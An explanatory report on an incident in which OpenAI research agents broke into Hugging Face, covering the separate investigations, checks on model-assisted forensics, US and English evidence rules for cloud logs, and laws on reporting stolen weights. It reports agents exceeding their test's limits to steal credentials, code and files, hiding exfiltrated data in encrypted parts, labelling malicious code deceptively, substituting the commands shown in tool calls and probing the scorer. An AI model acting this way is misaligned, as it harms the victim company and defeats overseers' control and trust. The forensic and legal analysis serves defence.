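OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

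| Account | Main evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Some of the agents' logs, and its own platform logs | No access to the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's internal systems |
| OpenAI | Its own systems and alerts, agent records, and files the agents had stored with another company | Depended on Hugging Face for Hugging Face's own records |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged | Covered events only up to 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's report |

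Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", although its first notice had mentioned a swarm of sandboxes. Wijk and colleagues later found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Commands sent through a shared base don't necessarily reveal how many agents sent them, so Hugging Face could have recorded the actions correctly without knowing how many agents were involved.

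The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face had presented its view as an inference, so it was easy to revise without discarding the timeline.

The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected how it described the duration, because the four and a half days covered the whole campaign, not just the time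 inside its systems.

The best evidence that the companies were investigating the same incident came from matching credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These matches are much stronger evidence than similar timing or techniques would have been.

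noze reports that Hugging Face used flow logs to rule out bulk extraction, apparently from an internal database, but this doesn't rule out smaller thefts. OpenAI says its agents downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private file. They also moved out a 16 MB private archive, in five encrypted parts, through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Traffic of that size to Hugging Face's own service would be hard to notice in a flow log.

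noze also reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised branches in its code. According to OpenAI, an agent had modified a private repository and proposed a change on a branch that was later deleted. Both statements can be true if Hugging Face was describing the state of the code after the deletion. An investigator who wants to know what happened has to search the history as well as the current state.

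Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls in which an agent had substituted a different command for the one shown. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.

To estimate how much was missing from its transcripts, the team took 100 random messages and tried to find the action that produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the message-board activity. A sample of 100 leaves a fair margin of error; if the team had traced 91 messages, for instance, the true share could plausibly be from 84% to 95%.

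The team also cannot rule out that agents altered the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that stored it. The team saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, it had no transcripts from the days when agents had administrator access.

The investigation was also not fully independent. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The team took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the scope began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later.

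OpenAI had seen warning signs before the attack. On 27 June, its responders traced an alert about scanning inside the research network to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. The responders had correctly identified the source, but an authorised test can still do unauthorised things, and so can a research job that turns out to belong to an employee.

### Checking analysis written by a model

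People could not have read all these records in the time available. Hugging Face first tried hosted AI models, but their safety systems blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

Much of the work was decoding, because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted their messages. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. A decoded password is easy to verify by comparing it with the real one, but a model's account of what an intruder was trying to do is much harder to check.

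Wijk and colleagues describe several failures of this kind. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the third agent might have overstated the problem.

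The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team admits that it often had to defer to the agents. The team did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. Using a model to investigate copies of itself is an avoidable risk when another capable model is available.

A forensic team can catch many of these errors with a few checks.

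1. Give the model a copy of the records and keep the hashed originals out of its reach.
2. Count the records that go in and the records the model has processed. A shortfall would reveal missing data like that in the draft chart.
3. Require a record number and an exact quotation for every claim, and use an ordinary program to confirm that each quotation is in the record. This catches invented evidence but not misinterpretation.
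4. Have a person read the original records behind every claim about identity, stolen files or intent.
5. Have a person check a random sample of the remaining claims, and a sample of the records the model dismissed as irrelevant.
6. Save the prompts, the model's version and its output, so that another expert can examine the process.

Sampling can help estimate the maximum likely number of errors. If reviewers checked 300 of 6,280 clusters at random and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1%. About 60 clusters could still be wrong, and even one could matter a great deal if it held the only evidence of an upload, so the fourth check can't rely on a sample.

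Logs can contain text written by the attacker, including instructions meant to mislead an AI model used to analyse them. The model should therefore not have access to live systems or be able to change the evidence. An open-weight model has an advantage in court because investigators can keep the exact version they used, while a hosted model may change or disappear before trial.

### Getting cloud logs into evidence

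In a US federal court, whoever offers a log has to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them do this by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. This bar is fairly low, so a judge may admit a log with gaps and leave the jury to decide how much to rely on it.

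The provider often doesn't have to send a witness. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record accurately. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

An engineer at the victim company can certify how she exported the CloudTrail records and that the hashes match. The chain of custody covers what happened to each copy after export. She can't speak from first-hand knowledge about how AWS generates the records, so the company may need a certificate from AWS. If the other side raises a serious dispute about the system, someone from AWS may have to testify. That witness can explain what a field means but usually doesn't know who was using the account.

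Opposing counsel may also object that a record is hearsay, meaning a statement that a person made outside court, offered to prove that the statement is true. Federal appeals courts have generally held that a record a machine makes by itself is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), one of those courts applied this rule to map coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. The same reasoning should cover the automatic log entry for an instance launch. It doesn't cover a job ticket typed by an engineer, although a court may admit the ticket as a business record if staff routinely wrote such tickets around the time of the events they describe. An incident report written for a lawsuit is much less likely to qualify.

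Authenticating a record doesn't prove who carried out the activity it describes. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), an appeals court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had not adequately shown that a social-media profile bearing the defendant's name was his. A principal (a cloud identity) named after an employee raises a similar problem, because the name alone doesn't prove that the employee was using it.

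A jury can't go through 17,600 actions one by one. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, if the other side can inspect the originals. A model could help prepare this summary, but a witness should be able to explain how the team made and checked it.

Conclusions that need specialist knowledge come under Rule 702. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that whoever calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to sufficient facts. Judges consider the method's error rate, whether others have tested and reviewed it, and whether specialists accept it. An expert who matches a launch event to a bill should have little trouble meeting this standard. A telemetry classifier that its developers tested only in a laboratory would be harder to defend. The tests of model ancestry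 have published error rates, but the expert would still have to show that the suspect model resembles the models used in those tests.

In 2025, a federal rules committee proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold machine-generated conclusions offered without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. In a criminal trial, the defendant also generally has a constitutional right to question the analyst whose findings the prosecution uses, so a certificate authenticating a log can't replace the analyst's testimony.

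English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that it was. The presumption makes it easier to use a cloud log as evidence, but it can be unfair to a defendant who has no access to the system. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters partly on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. A defendant accused based on a provider's logs would face a similar difficulty, because only the provider can inspect the machines that produced them. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule.

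### Who has to be told about stolen weights?

Some AI laws mention the theft of model weights, but theft alone doesn't necessarily trigger a duty to report it. The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU.

| Rule | When theft of weights is reportable | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
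| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | When it results in death or injury | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | When it is a serious cybersecurity breach, with no injury required | 5 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers unauthorised access to model weights as well as their modification and exfiltration, so investigators don't have to prove that a copy left the company. But it covers these acts only if they result in death or bodily injury. It separately covers actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer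 must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24, so the law leaves out many companies with valuable weights. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they protect unreleased weights.

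Older summaries of New York's RAISE Act can be misleading because they may describe the version passed in 2025, which the New York State Senate's text of the later amendment repeals and replaces. The 2025 version would have covered the theft of model weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it aligned some key definitions with California's.

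The requirement of death or injury comes from an encyclopaedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, so a developer should confirm it in the statute. The same entry gives a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to IRMI, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California asks for the same four items.

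The EU code is voluntary, and its reporting commitments apply to signatories whose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk. It lists exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory has to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that haven't signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the EU's AI Act, but the Act defines these incidents by their harmful effects.

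None of these rules requires anyone to report stolen GPU time alone, but other laws may apply if the intruder also reached personal data. Under the EU's data-protection law, for example, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The training set might contain personal data, so investigators should check what else was in the storage bucket even when the weights were the obvious target.
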